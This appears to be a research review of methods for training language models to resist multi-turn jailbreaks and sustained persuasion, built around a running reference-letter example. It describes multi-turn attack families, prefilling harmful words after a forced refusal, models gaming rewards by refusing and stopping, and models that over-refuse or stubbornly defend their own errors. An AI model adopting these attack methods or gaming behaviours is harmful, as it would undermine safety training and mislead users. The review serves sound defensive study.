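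### Scoring a reply by how the conversation ends

Future reward relies on being able to rewind a conversation. The trainer stops at turn $t$, has the model write two different replies $y_t$ and $y_t'$ to the same history, continues both conversations to the end, and scores the endings as $R(\tau)$ and $R(\tau')$. If one reply leads to a much better ending, training should make that reply more likely, even if both looked fine when the model wrote them.

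*MTSA* brought this method to safety training, and its derivation follows Gao and colleagues. The starting point is the change a trainer would ideally make to the model in a single update. The new model should prefer replies with high values but stay close to the old one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q(s, y)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

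The number $\eta$ sets how large a step the trainer allows, and a small $\eta$ makes any departure from the old model expensive. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s, y)}}{Z(s)}$$

Each reply keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its value. $Z(s)$ is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

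$$Q(s, y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)} + \log Z(s)\right)$$

$Z(s)$ is a nuisance, because computing it would require adding up over every reply the model could possibly write. But it is the same for all replies to the same history. Subtracting the equation for $y'$ from the equation for $y$ removes it:

$$Q(s, y) - Q(s, y') = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s)}\right)$$

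The right-hand side contains only probabilities that the trainer can read off the two models. The left-hand side is unknown, but the two continued conversations provide an estimate of it. $R(\tau)$ is one random draw whose average is $Q(s, y)$, and $R(\tau')$ does the same for $Q(s, y')$. Their difference is therefore right on average. The trainer puts it in place of the values and penalises the squared mismatch:

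$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t' \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t' \mid s_t)}\right] - \big[R(\tau) - R(\tau')\big]\right)^2$$

A squared loss suits noisy targets because the prediction that minimises it is their mean. No single pair of endings has to be accurate.

Many reinforcement learning methods instead train a critic, a second network that reads an unfinished conversation and predicts its final score. A critic for a large language model is usually another large language model, so it takes a lot of memory, and according to *MTSA*, its predictions in multi-turn training are often poor. Future reward uses actual endings instead of these predictions, and the subtraction removes $Z(s)$, which would also have needed estimating.

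In the letter example, the per-turn judge gave both third-turn replies a score of 1. The trainer continues the conversation from each reply. After the reply that keeps the true dates, the manager asks for the award, the model leaves it out, and the conversation ends with a score of 0.9. After the reply that says three years, the manager points out that the letter is already a little generous, the model adds the award, and the conversation ends with a score of 0.2. The target is the difference between the two scores, $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$.

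Let $d$ be the difference between the two log-ratios, and let $1/\eta = 2$. The loss is $(2d - 0.7)^2$. Before the update, the model matches its old copy, so $d = 0$ and the loss is 0.49. The loss reaches zero at $d = 0.35$. Since $e^{0.35}$ is about 1.42, the update should multiply the odds of the honest reply over the rounded one by 1.42. If these were the only two possible replies and began equally likely, the probability of the honest one would rise from 50 to about 59 percent. Three updates with the same gap between endings would raise it to 74 percent.

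The same pair would affect DPO differently. DPO uses only which reply won, so it treats endings scored 0.56 and 0.55 the same as endings scored 0.9 and 0.2. Its loss keeps falling as the winning reply becomes more likely relative to the losing one, without limit. Under the method described here, the 0.01 gap would be the target, and moving the odds past it would raise the loss again.

The step size is hard to set in practice. *ShallowDefend* reproduced this method on Qwen3-8B and at first rescaled the rewards, which put the target for the log-ratio difference at about 1. That should multiply the odds by 2.7, and the optimiser reached the target, but the model's behaviour did not change. Restoring the original reward scale raised the target to around 350, and the method began to work. A reply is hundreds of tokens long, so a difference of 1 spread over all of them barely alters the choice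 of any one token. The 0.35 in the letter example therefore illustrates the arithmetic, but a real trainer would probably need a much larger $\eta$. However, a target of 350 is far from the small, controlled step from the old model that the method was meant to take.

### Where future reward goes wrong

Scores based on how a conversation ends are noisy. Suppose the score is pass or fail, and the conversation passes 90 percent of the time after the honest reply and 20 percent of the time after the rounded one. The true difference is 0.7, but a single pair of continuations gives a difference of 1 in 72 percent of cases, 0 in 26 percent and −1 in 2 percent. A modest number of examples is enough when the gap is this wide. If the chances were 55 and 45 percent, it would take about 50 pairs just to bring the typical error down to the size of the gap. Subtle early concessions probably have small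 effects like this, and they are the cases future reward is meant to catch.

*MTSA* also builds its pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring trajectories. This sensibly avoids wasting effort on ties, but it exaggerates differences. In the pass-or-fail example, discarding pairs in which both trajectories have the same outcome raises the average target from 0.7 to 0.95.

The choice of turn matters at least as much, because the loss can credit an early reply only if the sampling procedure reaches it. Gao and colleagues pick a turn at random from each conversation, so they would pick the third turn of the letter example a quarter of the time. *MTSA* begins training by rewriting replies at turns already found to be harmful and continuing from there. If the judge doesn't flag the rounded dates, *MTSA* may never branch from the third turn, and the early concession would go unpenalized, as it does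 under per-turn reward.

Rewriting can also supply an honest reply for comparison when the model always rounds up the dates. Gao and colleagues prove that their method can match any model whose conversations and replies the training data covers, with an error that grows in proportion to the number of turns. This guarantee does not extend to behaviour that the current model almost never shows, but rewritten replies supply some of that behaviour. The equation for the difference in values holds for any two replies, including rewritten ones, although the proof assumes that the current model wrote both.

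The value of the third reply also still depends on how the model handles the fourth. If training has already taught the model to refuse to invent awards, the conversation ends well whether or not the third reply rounds the dates, and the target for that reply shrinks to almost nothing. The model then never learns to avoid rounding the dates. That might be acceptable against the attackers used in training, because the concession no longer leads to invented awards, but it could do so again with a more persuasive manager.

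The return must also include helpfulness, as it does in *MTSA*. Otherwise the model could get a perfect score by refusing to write the letter at all.

Future reward reflects a failure in the middle of a conversation only if the judge scores more than the last reply. The derivation allows $R(\tau)$ to be any score for the whole conversation, so a trainer could use the mixture of worst and average turn from *SaFeR-Steer* as the return. Continuing the conversations also adds tokens; *MTSA* reports that training and regeneration together used about 20 percent more than training on the last turn alone.

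### Training on single exchanges, with a bound on the whole conversation

All three signals so far need multi-turn conversations to train on. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to do without them. They train on 400 harmful requests, each with a safe reply and a rejected one, and ask what would have to be true for this to protect a model over many turns.

A low training loss doesn't by itself limit the risk of unsafe replies. The paper's first result compares two hypothetical models that behave identically on every training prompt, so their losses are equal. In conversations unlike those prompts, one model gives $T$ unsafe replies over $T$ turns and the other gives none. The paper also shows that small risks accumulate over turns, much as they do over repeated attempts.

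The positive result needs some definitions. Let $u_\pi(c)$ be the probability that model $\pi$ writes an unsafe token next at point $c$, where a point consists of the conversation so far and the part of the reply already written. $\mathcal{R}_T$ is the expected number of unsafe replies in $T$ turns. $B$ is the expected total of $u_{\text{base}}(c)$, the original model's unsafe probabilities, over the risky points that the newly trained model passes through. The theorem states that

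$$\mathcal{R}_T(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \Big[1 - \rho\,\big(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}\big)\Big]\, B + L$$

It rests on three assumptions. First, every unsafe reply must contain at least one risky point, where the model writes an unsafe token. Second, some of the risky points must be covered. A covered point has a counterpart in the training data with the same harmful intention, and training has cut the unsafe probability at that counterpart by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$. The covered points account for a share $\rho$ of $B$. Third, risk must carry over between a conversation and its counterpart. The new model may be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to write an unsafe token in the conversation as at the counterpart, and the original model at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to write one at the counterpart as in the conversation.

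The proof follows the unsafe probability from the conversation to its counterpart $\bar{c}$ and back:

$$u_{\text{new}}(c) \le e^{\varepsilon} u_{\text{new}}(\bar{c}) \le e^{\varepsilon - \Delta} u_{\text{base}}(\bar{c}) \le e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta} u_{\text{base}}(c)$$

Each crossing may lose a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is why $\varepsilon$ appears twice. The covered points contribute at most $\rho\, e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta} B$ to the total risk, and the uncovered points contribute at most $(1 - \rho)B$ plus the leakage $L$, the extra risk where training has made the model worse. Adding these bounds gives the theorem.

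Suppose training makes unsafe tokens ten times less likely at the counterparts, so $\Delta$ is about 2.3, and 80 percent of the risk is covered. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and no leakage, the bound is 42 percent of $B$. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$ it is 108 percent, so it guarantees no improvement. The theorem guarantees that training helps only when $\Delta$ is greater than $2\varepsilon$. Even perfect suppression can't bring the bound below 20 percent of $B$, because that share of the risk is uncovered.

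To achieve the suppression, Li and colleagues solve a credit-assignment problem inside each reply. They compare the original model with a copy whose ability to refuse has been removed, and give token $j$ of the safe reply a score $r_j$ for how much more likely the original model finds it. They then pass part of each score back to earlier tokens:

$$G_j = r_j + \lambda\, G_{j+1}$$

The method gives each token a total, which is its own score plus the discounted scores of the tokens after it. In "I cannot help", the word "cannot" is the clearest sign of refusal, but "I" gets some credit for leading to it. If the three words score 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4 and the discount $\lambda$ is 0.5, the total for "I" is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.8. Training puts more weight on tokens with high totals. These totals resemble discounted future reward, but they only count tokens in the same reply, not later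 turns. In the rejected replies, the method selects certain positions and lowers the probability of both the rejected token and its likely substitutes.

Even if the theorem gives a bound below $B$, that doesn't prove that training reduced the risk. $B$ uses the original model's probabilities, but in conversations that the new model had, and the original model might have had different ones. The quantities $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ also depend on the attack, and Li and colleagues report no estimates of either. They note that $\varepsilon$ has to include any effect of the conversation itself. If twenty friendly turns make the model much more willing to help, as gradual persuasion is meant to do, $\varepsilon$ is large and the guarantee disappears.

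In the letter example, a training pair might contain a single request for a reference that includes an invented award, with an honest reply and a dishonest one. This pair could stand in for the fourth turn if the three earlier drafts don't change the model's behaviour too much. The third turn would need its own pair about rounded dates, which a trainer who didn't think rounding was harmful would never have written.

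## Which training signal has worked better in experiments?

The two most relevant papers seem to contradict each other, but much of the contradiction arises because "scoring every turn" means different things in each. *MTSA* argues that harm accumulates over a conversation, so safety training that covers only the last turn will generalise poorly. It therefore scores replies by how the conversation ends. *ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, rewards only the last turn. In its experiments, spreading the reward over all the turns made the model less safe and too ready to comply.

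### The case for future reward

*MTSA* compares future reward with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, and IPO. IPO is similar to DPO but aims for a fixed gap between the better and worse reply instead of an ever larger one. The paper measures how often each trained model beat the original on safety and on helpfulness. After three rounds, the model trained with future reward was clearly ahead of the others.

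Testing the argument about the last turn, though, would require comparing future reward with the same method restricted to the last turn. SFT, DPO and IPO don't provide that comparison, because they differ from future reward in their loss functions as well as in what they score.

*MTSA* estimates that future reward trains on 1,176 tokens, 34 percent fewer than the 1,792 used in last-turn training, but needs another 982 to regenerate the rest of the conversation. The paper reports an overall increase of 17 percent, which is the extra tokens divided by the new total. Measured against last-turn training, the increase is 20 percent. The researchers consider this acceptable because training on a token takes more computation than generating one.

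There is also evidence from ordinary dialogue, where Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with future reward in conversations with a simulated user. It did better on later turns than a model trained with DPO, and in long conversations it outperformed Llama-3.1-70B. But their criticism of last-turn training is narrower than the one in *MTSA*, because it applies only to histories that another model wrote.

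### Writing down a decision before replying

The defender in *ShallowDefend* writes two short lines before every reply. In the first, it assesses the user's real intent and whether helping could cause harm. In the second, it writes its decision, either "comply" or "refuse". When the manager asks for the award, the defender might write that the company never gave one and that the letter would mislead an employer, and it would then decide to refuse. On the first turn, it would decide to comply.

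The design starts from the finding that safety training mostly affects the opening words of a reply. The researchers make the model commit itself in those words rather than trying to spread the effect further into the reply. Everything the model writes afterwards is conditioned on that commitment.

A decision in a fixed format is also easy to score. In the rule-based version, the model earns 1 if its last decision matches the known type of conversation and an actual reply follows, and 0 otherwise. Without the second condition, the model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. In the judge-based version, a classifier from HarmBench reads the conversation and the last reply. It gives 1 for refusing or safely redirecting a harmful request. In a harmless conversation, it gives 1 only for a helpful answer.

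The goals in the harmful training conversations come from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and the researchers kept separate goals for testing. They randomly assigned each training goal to one of five families of attack: Crescendo, an automated form of foot-in-the-door, SEMA, Echoing, and Hidden Intention Streamline. SEMA uses an attacker that some of the same researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, and the last two families come from the study that employed professional red-teamers. The other half of the data consists of matched harmless conversations from UltraChat.

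### Results on the same data

The researchers trained several rival methods on the same conversations. Besides SFT, DPO and *MTSA*, they included Yan and colleagues' method, which applies DPO to risky intermediate replies as well as final ones, and X-Boundary, which separates harmful from harmless text in the model's internal activations. They tested every model on 3,738 conversations from five sources, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. The average safe rates, in percent, were as follows:

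| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 46.1 |
| SFT | 75.9 | 59.9 |
| DPO | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| *MTSA* | 69.2 | 84.8 |
| Yan and colleagues | 67.2 | 85.7 |
| X-Boundary | 86.3 | 64.6 |
| *ShallowDefend*, rule | 90.4 | 93.4 |
| *ShallowDefend*, judge | 92.9 | 87.6 |

*ShallowDefend* ranks first on both models, but the order of the other methods changes almost completely between them. SFT does better than DPO on Llama but 20 points worse on Qwen. X-Boundary is the best of the other methods on Llama but among the worst on Qwen. A result from a single model is therefore weak evidence of which signal is better.

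Some of the instability comes from tuning. With their published settings, DPO, *MTSA*, X-Boundary and Yan and colleagues' method all left Qwen3-8B about as unsafe as before, so the researchers had to adjust each one. For DPO, they raised the learning rate and trained for eight epochs (passes through the data). On Llama, they kept the published settings. Tuning DPO there might also improve its results, which could explain part of SFT's 6.5-point lead over it on that model.

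The instruction to assess and decide accounts for part of the gain, and training accounts for the rest. The instruction raised the untrained Qwen's safe rate from 46.1 to about 71 percent in both versions. It helped Llama much less, bringing the safe rate to 66.3 percent in the rule-based version and 60.5 percent in the judge-based one.

The table's most informative comparison for future reward is *MTSA* against DPO. The two tied on Llama, but future reward was 4.6 points ahead on Qwen. About three-quarters of that lead came from the conversations by professional red-teamers, where it scored 70.9 percent against DPO's 53.6. The Qwen model trained with future reward also refused considerably more harmless requests, so part of the gain may come from refusing more often in general. This rerun of *MTSA* used *ShallowDefend*'s scripted conversations, without the attacker that learns alongside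 the defender, so it tests only the future-reward loss, not the full method.

The red-teamers' conversations are the hardest of the five sources, and *ShallowDefend*'s lead is least certain there. The rule-based version reached 75.2 percent on Qwen, but its margin of error overlaps that of *MTSA*. The judge-based version's overall lead on Qwen is also small, and its results overlap those of the strongest rival on every source. The rule-based version did better when the researchers rescored everything with five other judges. It ranked first or second on Qwen in all 25 combinations of judge and source, while the judge-based version fell outside the top two in nine.

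### Removing one part at a time

*ShallowDefend* differs from the other methods in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show why it performed best. It scores the last turn, has the model write its own side of the history, uses reinforcement learning and requires a written decision. The researchers therefore changed one element at a time on Llama.

Spreading the reward over all turns lowered safety and brought over-refusal to its lowest level. The paper attributes this to easy turns dominating the training signal. For example, if an attack and a harmless conversation each have five turns, and only the attack's last request is harmful, complying is right on nine of the ten turns. A reward spread over all ten would mostly reinforce complying, and the one necessary refusal would contribute little.

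Removing the decision line hurt results more than any other change. The safe rate fell on every source, and on the red-teamers' conversations it fell below the original model's 38 percent, even though the assessment, the data and the judge's reward on the last turn were all still in place. This suggests that the strong results came from combining the final-turn reward with an explicit decision it could act on, rather than from the reward alone. Removing the assessment but keeping the decision reduced safety much less, though the model then refused more harmless requests.

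Another variant was trained only on the words up to and including the decision, not on the reply. It remained robust, which suggests that much of the useful learning comes from the text before the reply.

The researchers also overwrote the decision at the final turn of 104 test attacks. When they forced "refuse", even the untrained models replied safely every time. When they forced "comply", the untrained models gave far fewer safe replies, but the trained models still gave many, so training had evidently changed the replies as well as the decisions. When the researchers forced "refuse" and then inserted the first words of a harmful answer, the trained Llama resisted for a while, but the trained Qwen did only slightly better than its untrained version. A user who can only send messages can't insert words into a reply.

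Changing the mixture of training data didn't remove the trade-off. A larger share of harmful conversations somewhat increased resistance to the human attacks, but it also led to many more refusals and much worse answers. A larger share of harmless conversations reduced over-refusal only slightly.

### Does training on earlier turns add anything?

Two other studies trained on selected early replies, which is closer to what *MTSA* recommends than spreading one reward over the whole conversation. Yan and colleagues compared standard DPO with their own version, which adds intermediate replies that often led to successful attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, the additions cut ActorAttack's success rate from 38.5 to 14.5 percent. The other gains were smaller. Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 20 to 16.5 percent on the same model, and on Llama-3-70B no attack's success rate fell by more than 1.5 points.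 All the training conversations came from attacks on Llama-3-8B, so the Qwen result at least shows that the benefit can carry over to a different model.

The defence in *Not All Turns Matter* uses its deletion test to choose which early replies to train on. The researchers ran their trained attacker on 5,000 harmful prompts, collected 4,464 successful conversations, and used them to build about 7,000 preference pairs for DPO. In 4,777 of the pairs, a refusal or a safe alternative replaces an openly harmful reply, and most of these harmful replies were the last in their conversation. The other 2,248 pairs cover replies that looked harmless but whose removal made the attack fail. In these pairs, the preferred reply still answers the question but gives less detail that could be misused and clearly states what the information is for.

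Training cut the average success rate of three multi-turn attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 62 percent to 9.0 percent. (The paper prints 58.6 as the starting average, which doesn't match its own three figures.) Yan and colleagues' method left the rate at 29.3 percent, and supervised fine-tuning on refusals placed at the first harmful reply left it at 13.6 percent.

Almost none of this depended on the early turns. Without the 2,248 early examples, the attacks succeeded 9.6 percent of the time on average. Each attack pursued 159 goals, so there were 43 successes out of 477 with the early examples and 46 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The early examples may have helped in another way, since the model scored 35.6 percent with them and 32.0 percent without them on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. But the experiment is very weak evidence that a trainer must correct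 early concessions to stop the final harm.

### Training on single exchanges

Results from *TRACE*, a method that Li and colleagues train on 400 single requests, suggest that the choice of turn may matter less than how training uses each reply. They tested it on five models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, against seven multi-turn attacks, five of which adapted to the model's replies. They counted an attack as successful if any reply was harmful. Attacks succeeded least often against models trained with *TRACE* in all 35 combinations of model and attack. The average success rate was 29.0 percent with *TRACE*, compared with 51.9 percent for the best rival on each model.

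On Llama-3.1-8B, *TRACE* lowered the average attack success rate from 59.9 to 27.1 percent. DPO lowered it only to 58.9, and five of the seven rival methods raised it. The rivals used the same 400 examples as *TRACE*, so the data alone can't explain the difference. Most of the reduction depended on giving some words of the safe reply more weight than others. When Li and colleagues removed this weighting, the rate rose to 50.4 percent, and when they added it to ordinary DPO, the rate for DPO fell to 41.3.

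The results also depended on how much credit passed backward within a reply, which is the credit-assignment problem on a smaller scale. Of the three settings, a discount of 0.5 worked best, with a rate of 27.1 percent. The rate was 43.6 percent when each word was scored only for its own contribution, and 40.3 percent with a discount of 0.9, which credited each word with nearly everything that followed.

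X-Teaming still succeeded 54.0 percent of the time on average and 76.7 percent against Qwen-3.5-9B. Some of the printed figures look wrong. The starting success rates for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to two decimal places on all seven attacks, so the size of the improvement on Qwen-3.5-27B is unknown. Three of the rival methods also have the same results on the red-teamers' conversations for two quite different models.

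*TRACE* and *ShallowDefend* can be roughly compared because both papers replayed those conversations to Llama-3.1-8B and scored the replies with a HarmBench classifier. *TRACE* counted a harmful reply on any turn and reduced the attack success rate from 68.0 to 22.8 percent. *ShallowDefend* counted only the last reply and reduced the rate from 51.0 to 27.0 percent with the rule and to 17.5 percent with the judge, though the judge-based version had trained on that classifier's verdicts. On this one test, training on 400 single exchanges seems to have worked about as well as training on whole conversations.

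### How far the two findings conflict

*MTSA* and *ShallowDefend* both score how a conversation ends, but they differ in which replies that score affects. The future reward in *MTSA* credits each early reply with the ending that followed from it. The variant that failed in *ShallowDefend* spreads the final outcome over the turns without isolating what each reply contributed. Its failure is a good reason not to spread rewards evenly, but it isn't evidence against future reward.

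The objection in *MTSA* also applies only weakly to *ShallowDefend*. It relies on Gao and colleagues' argument about histories that another model wrote, but the defender in *ShallowDefend* writes its own side of the history.

The attacks also favour different signals. The attacker in *MTSA* reads each reply and can exploit a concession on the next turn, so early replies affect the ending. The scripted manager asks for the award in the same words even if the defender keeps the true dates. With this script, early firmness changes the ending only through the model's own earlier replies, so future reward gives less information about which early replies are better.

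Finally, the tests in *ShallowDefend* build to a harmful final request, and the judges score only the last reply. A model that rounded up the dates and then left out the award would get full marks. Final-turn reward trains for exactly what these tests measure. That is a reasonable goal when only the last request is dangerous, but the tests don't show how well this reward works when the harm is spread across the conversation.

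For attacks with a decisive last request, the evidence favours final-turn reward combined with a written decision. The team that designed this method tested it on two 8-billion-parameter models against scripted attacks, and lists adaptive attackers as an open limitation. In all the safety experiments described here, the best-performing method was the researchers' own, so the other results call for the same caution.

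### Testing for slow erosion

Suppose the manager tells the model at the start that the employee was adequate and often late. The manager then asks for slightly warmer wording in each of fifteen revisions, and the letter ends up describing the most dependable person the company ever hired. Refusing is not obviously the right decision on any turn, even the fifteenth, so the rule in *ShallowDefend* has nothing sensible to check.

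An experiment on resisting gradual persuasion would train four groups of copies of the same model, each with a different reward. The first would reward the last turn, the second would reward each turn separately, the third would share the reward for the final outcome equally across turns, and the fourth would score each reply by what happens after it. All four groups would train on their own replies to the same adaptive attacker, with the same amount of computation. Half the copies in each group would write down a decision before replying, to separate the effect of the reward from that of the format.

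The conversations would need to stop at random points, so that the last turn has no special status. A judge would compare the finished letter with the facts the manager gave at the start and also record the worst reply in the conversation. Matched conversations would include real reasons for warmer wording, such as a performance review the manager had forgotten, so that a model couldn't score well by refusing to revise. The test would use attackers that none of the copies had encountered. If the true success rates were 30 and 25 percent, detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,250 test conversations for each copy, and several training runs to check that the gap wasn't due to chance in a single run.

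If future reward outperformed final-turn reward only when the attacker could exploit earlier concessions, that would support the central argument in *MTSA* and explain why scripted tests don't show this advantage. If final-turn reward worked just as well with random stopping points, trainers could use the simpler signal and avoid replaying conversations.

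## How are models trained to hold a position under sustained argument?

When the manager simply insists that three years is accurate, the model has to keep talking, since there is nothing to refuse. It has to explain why it still thinks the figure is two years and seven months, and change its answer only for a good reason, such as the contract with an earlier start date.

Trainers need at least two measures of success: how often the model abandons a right answer, and how often it gives up a wrong one when corrected. A model could score perfectly on the first by never agreeing with anyone, or on the second by always agreeing, so neither measure is enough alone.

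### Persuasion-Balanced Training

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduces Persuasion-Balanced Training, which takes its examples from arguments over trivia questions between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model first answers alone, because otherwise the second tends to copy the first. They then alternate between persuading and being persuaded. The persuader writes three versions of its message, one relying on logic, one on emotion and one on a claim to expertise. The other model writes two replies, one when told to agree and one when told never to change its answer. Each version starts its own branch, so a single question produces a tree of possible conversations. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

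Each reply $y$ in the tree then gets a score:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in \text{children}(y)} s(y')$$

Each reply earns 1 point if it gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and its total also includes the points earned by the replies that follow it. One of the questions asks when Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley, and the right answer is 1931. Suppose one model has said 1931 and the other argues for 1998. If the first model gives in, the branch ends on a wrong answer and the reply scores 0. If it holds to 1931, the reply earns 1 point, and two later replies that also give 1931 bring its total to 3. The reply that holds and the reply that gives in become a preference pair for DPO, with the first preferred. This is an early form of future reward, since a reply earns credit for right answers that come after it.

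Taken literally, the formula also favours long arguments. A mistaken model that accepts a correction ends the branch with a score of 1, while one that keeps arguing can score higher because its opponent's further correct replies add to the total. The trained models learned to accept corrections, so this effect can't have dominated the data.

Pairs that taught resistance were more common than pairs that taught acceptance, so the researchers discarded some to make the numbers equal. They also trained a resist-only and an accept-only version for comparison. The results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent, were as follows:

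| Training | Adopted misinformation | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Accept-only | 85.8 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resist-only | 15.1 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Balanced | 22.7 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Resist-only training does best in the first column, which comes from FARM, a test in which an adversary argues for a false answer over several rounds. But the resist-only model accepted fewer than one correction in seven (last column). In one example, a resist-only model had claimed that only Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. When told that Martin Peters also scored, it replied that Peters's goal was an own goal by a German player.

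Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that training a model only to resist persuasion, or only to accept it, over-corrects. The evidence is strong for resist-only training, which made acceptance of corrections collapse on all three models they tested. In some resist-only runs, the 70B model learned not to answer at all, which explains why the resist-only version kept fewer right answers than the untrained model. The evidence is more mixed for accept-only training, which made models easier to misinform but raised acceptance of corrections only on the 70B model and slightly lowered it on the two smaller ones.

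The balanced model also stopped changing its answers when a user merely asked whether it was sure. The untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1 to 40.1 percent after that question, while the balanced model's rose from 73.2 to 73.4 percent.

The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to a balanced 8B model's choices to find out what decided whether it changed its answer. The probabilities the 8B model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choices with 96 percent accuracy. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities is sensible for trivia, since a model often recognises a right answer it failed to produce. It helps less with the reference letter, because nothing the model learned in training makes one start date for this employee more plausible than another. The model has to rely on the contract instead,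 and arguing about trivia gives it little practice at weighing a document.

### Balance is harder on questions the model can't answer

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and about safety. Each conversation contained three prewritten messages arguing for one option. If Llama-3.1-8B had started with the right answer, the messages argued for a wrong one, and if it had started wrong, they argued for the right one. GPT-4o-mini wrote the ideal replies for training. The figures are percentages after the third message:

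| Training | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 71.7 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| Resist-only | 0.7 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| Balanced | 14.0 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 89.4 |

On safety questions, the results of balanced training were close to ideal, although the correction rates for the trained models rest on only about 50 questions because training also raised their accuracy before any persuasion. On knowledge questions, the balanced model still abandoned nearly three-quarters of its correct answers. It had answered only 38 percent of those questions correctly before any persuasion, so it often had no firm knowledge to check the argument against.

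The messages gave the model being trained little basis for telling corrections from misleading arguments, because both kinds opened by announcing a supposedly correct answer and a single model wrote most of both. Open models without this training also responded little to the argument in a message. Across seven of them, repeating the wrong option with no argument overturned 76.0 percent of right answers, compared with 74.0 percent for messages that cited evidence.

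### How a consistency reward teaches stubbornness

Suppose the model misreads a date and tells the manager that the employee stayed two years and five months. The manager points out the mistake, and the true figure is two years and seven months. A trainer who wants the model to stand its ground might reward each later reply that matches the first answer, $a_0$. A trainer who knows the correct answer, $a^*$, can reward each reply that matches that instead:

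$$r_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{1}[a_t = a_0], \qquad r_{\text{truth}} = \mathbb{1}[a_t = a^*]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Over four more turns, a model that sticks to five months gets 4 under the consistency reward and 0 under the truth reward. A model that corrects itself immediately gets 0 under the consistency reward and 4 under the truth reward. The consistency reward therefore trains the model to defend its own mistakes, even when the manager has the contract open.

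The two rewards are identical whenever the first answer is right, so a trainer who tests only such cases won't notice the difference. For the same reason, a truth reward isn't enough by itself. If every training conversation starts from a right answer and the user always argues for a wrong one, a model that ignores all arguments gets a perfect score under either reward. If the user instead corrects a wrong first answer in half the conversations, a model that ignores every argument or gives in to every argument scores 50% under the truth reward. To do better, it has to tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

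### Fine-tuning on the model's own failures

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then sent up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. They used only conversations in which the model's first answer was right. GPT-4o wrote the messages, with variations such as a polite tone, added statistics or a claim of authority. After each message, the researchers asked the original question again separately and read the answer from the model's first token, because a model may reject an argument in its reply while its answer shifts.

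For each model they collected 500 cases in which it had given way, and used 400 for fine-tuning and 100 for testing. The training replies named the persuasive tactic and kept the right answer. As an alternative, they tried a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to maintain correct answers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model did not give way:

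| Model | No intervention | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

(The models start above zero because the test mixes many kinds of persuasion, and each case had defeated the model under only some of them.)

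Fine-tuning hardly changed either Llama model, and a one-line instruction worked better. GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, while the other models were fine-tuned with a method that trains only a small add-on. Mistral improved a lot with that same method, so the difference in method can't fully explain the Llama results. Huang and colleagues don't establish the cause, but the Llama models may have learned to write replies that name the tactic without changing the bare yes or no that the test scores.

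The 98.6 percent for GPT-4o-mini is also hard to interpret, because the researchers never tested whether it would accept a correction to a wrong answer. A model that ignored every argument would score 100 percent. There is a serious possibility that GPT-4o-mini was doing this, given how resist-only training affected the models of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues and Tan and colleagues.

Asking models to state their confidence along with each answer, a plausible safeguard, made them less resistant to persuasion in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set.

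### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

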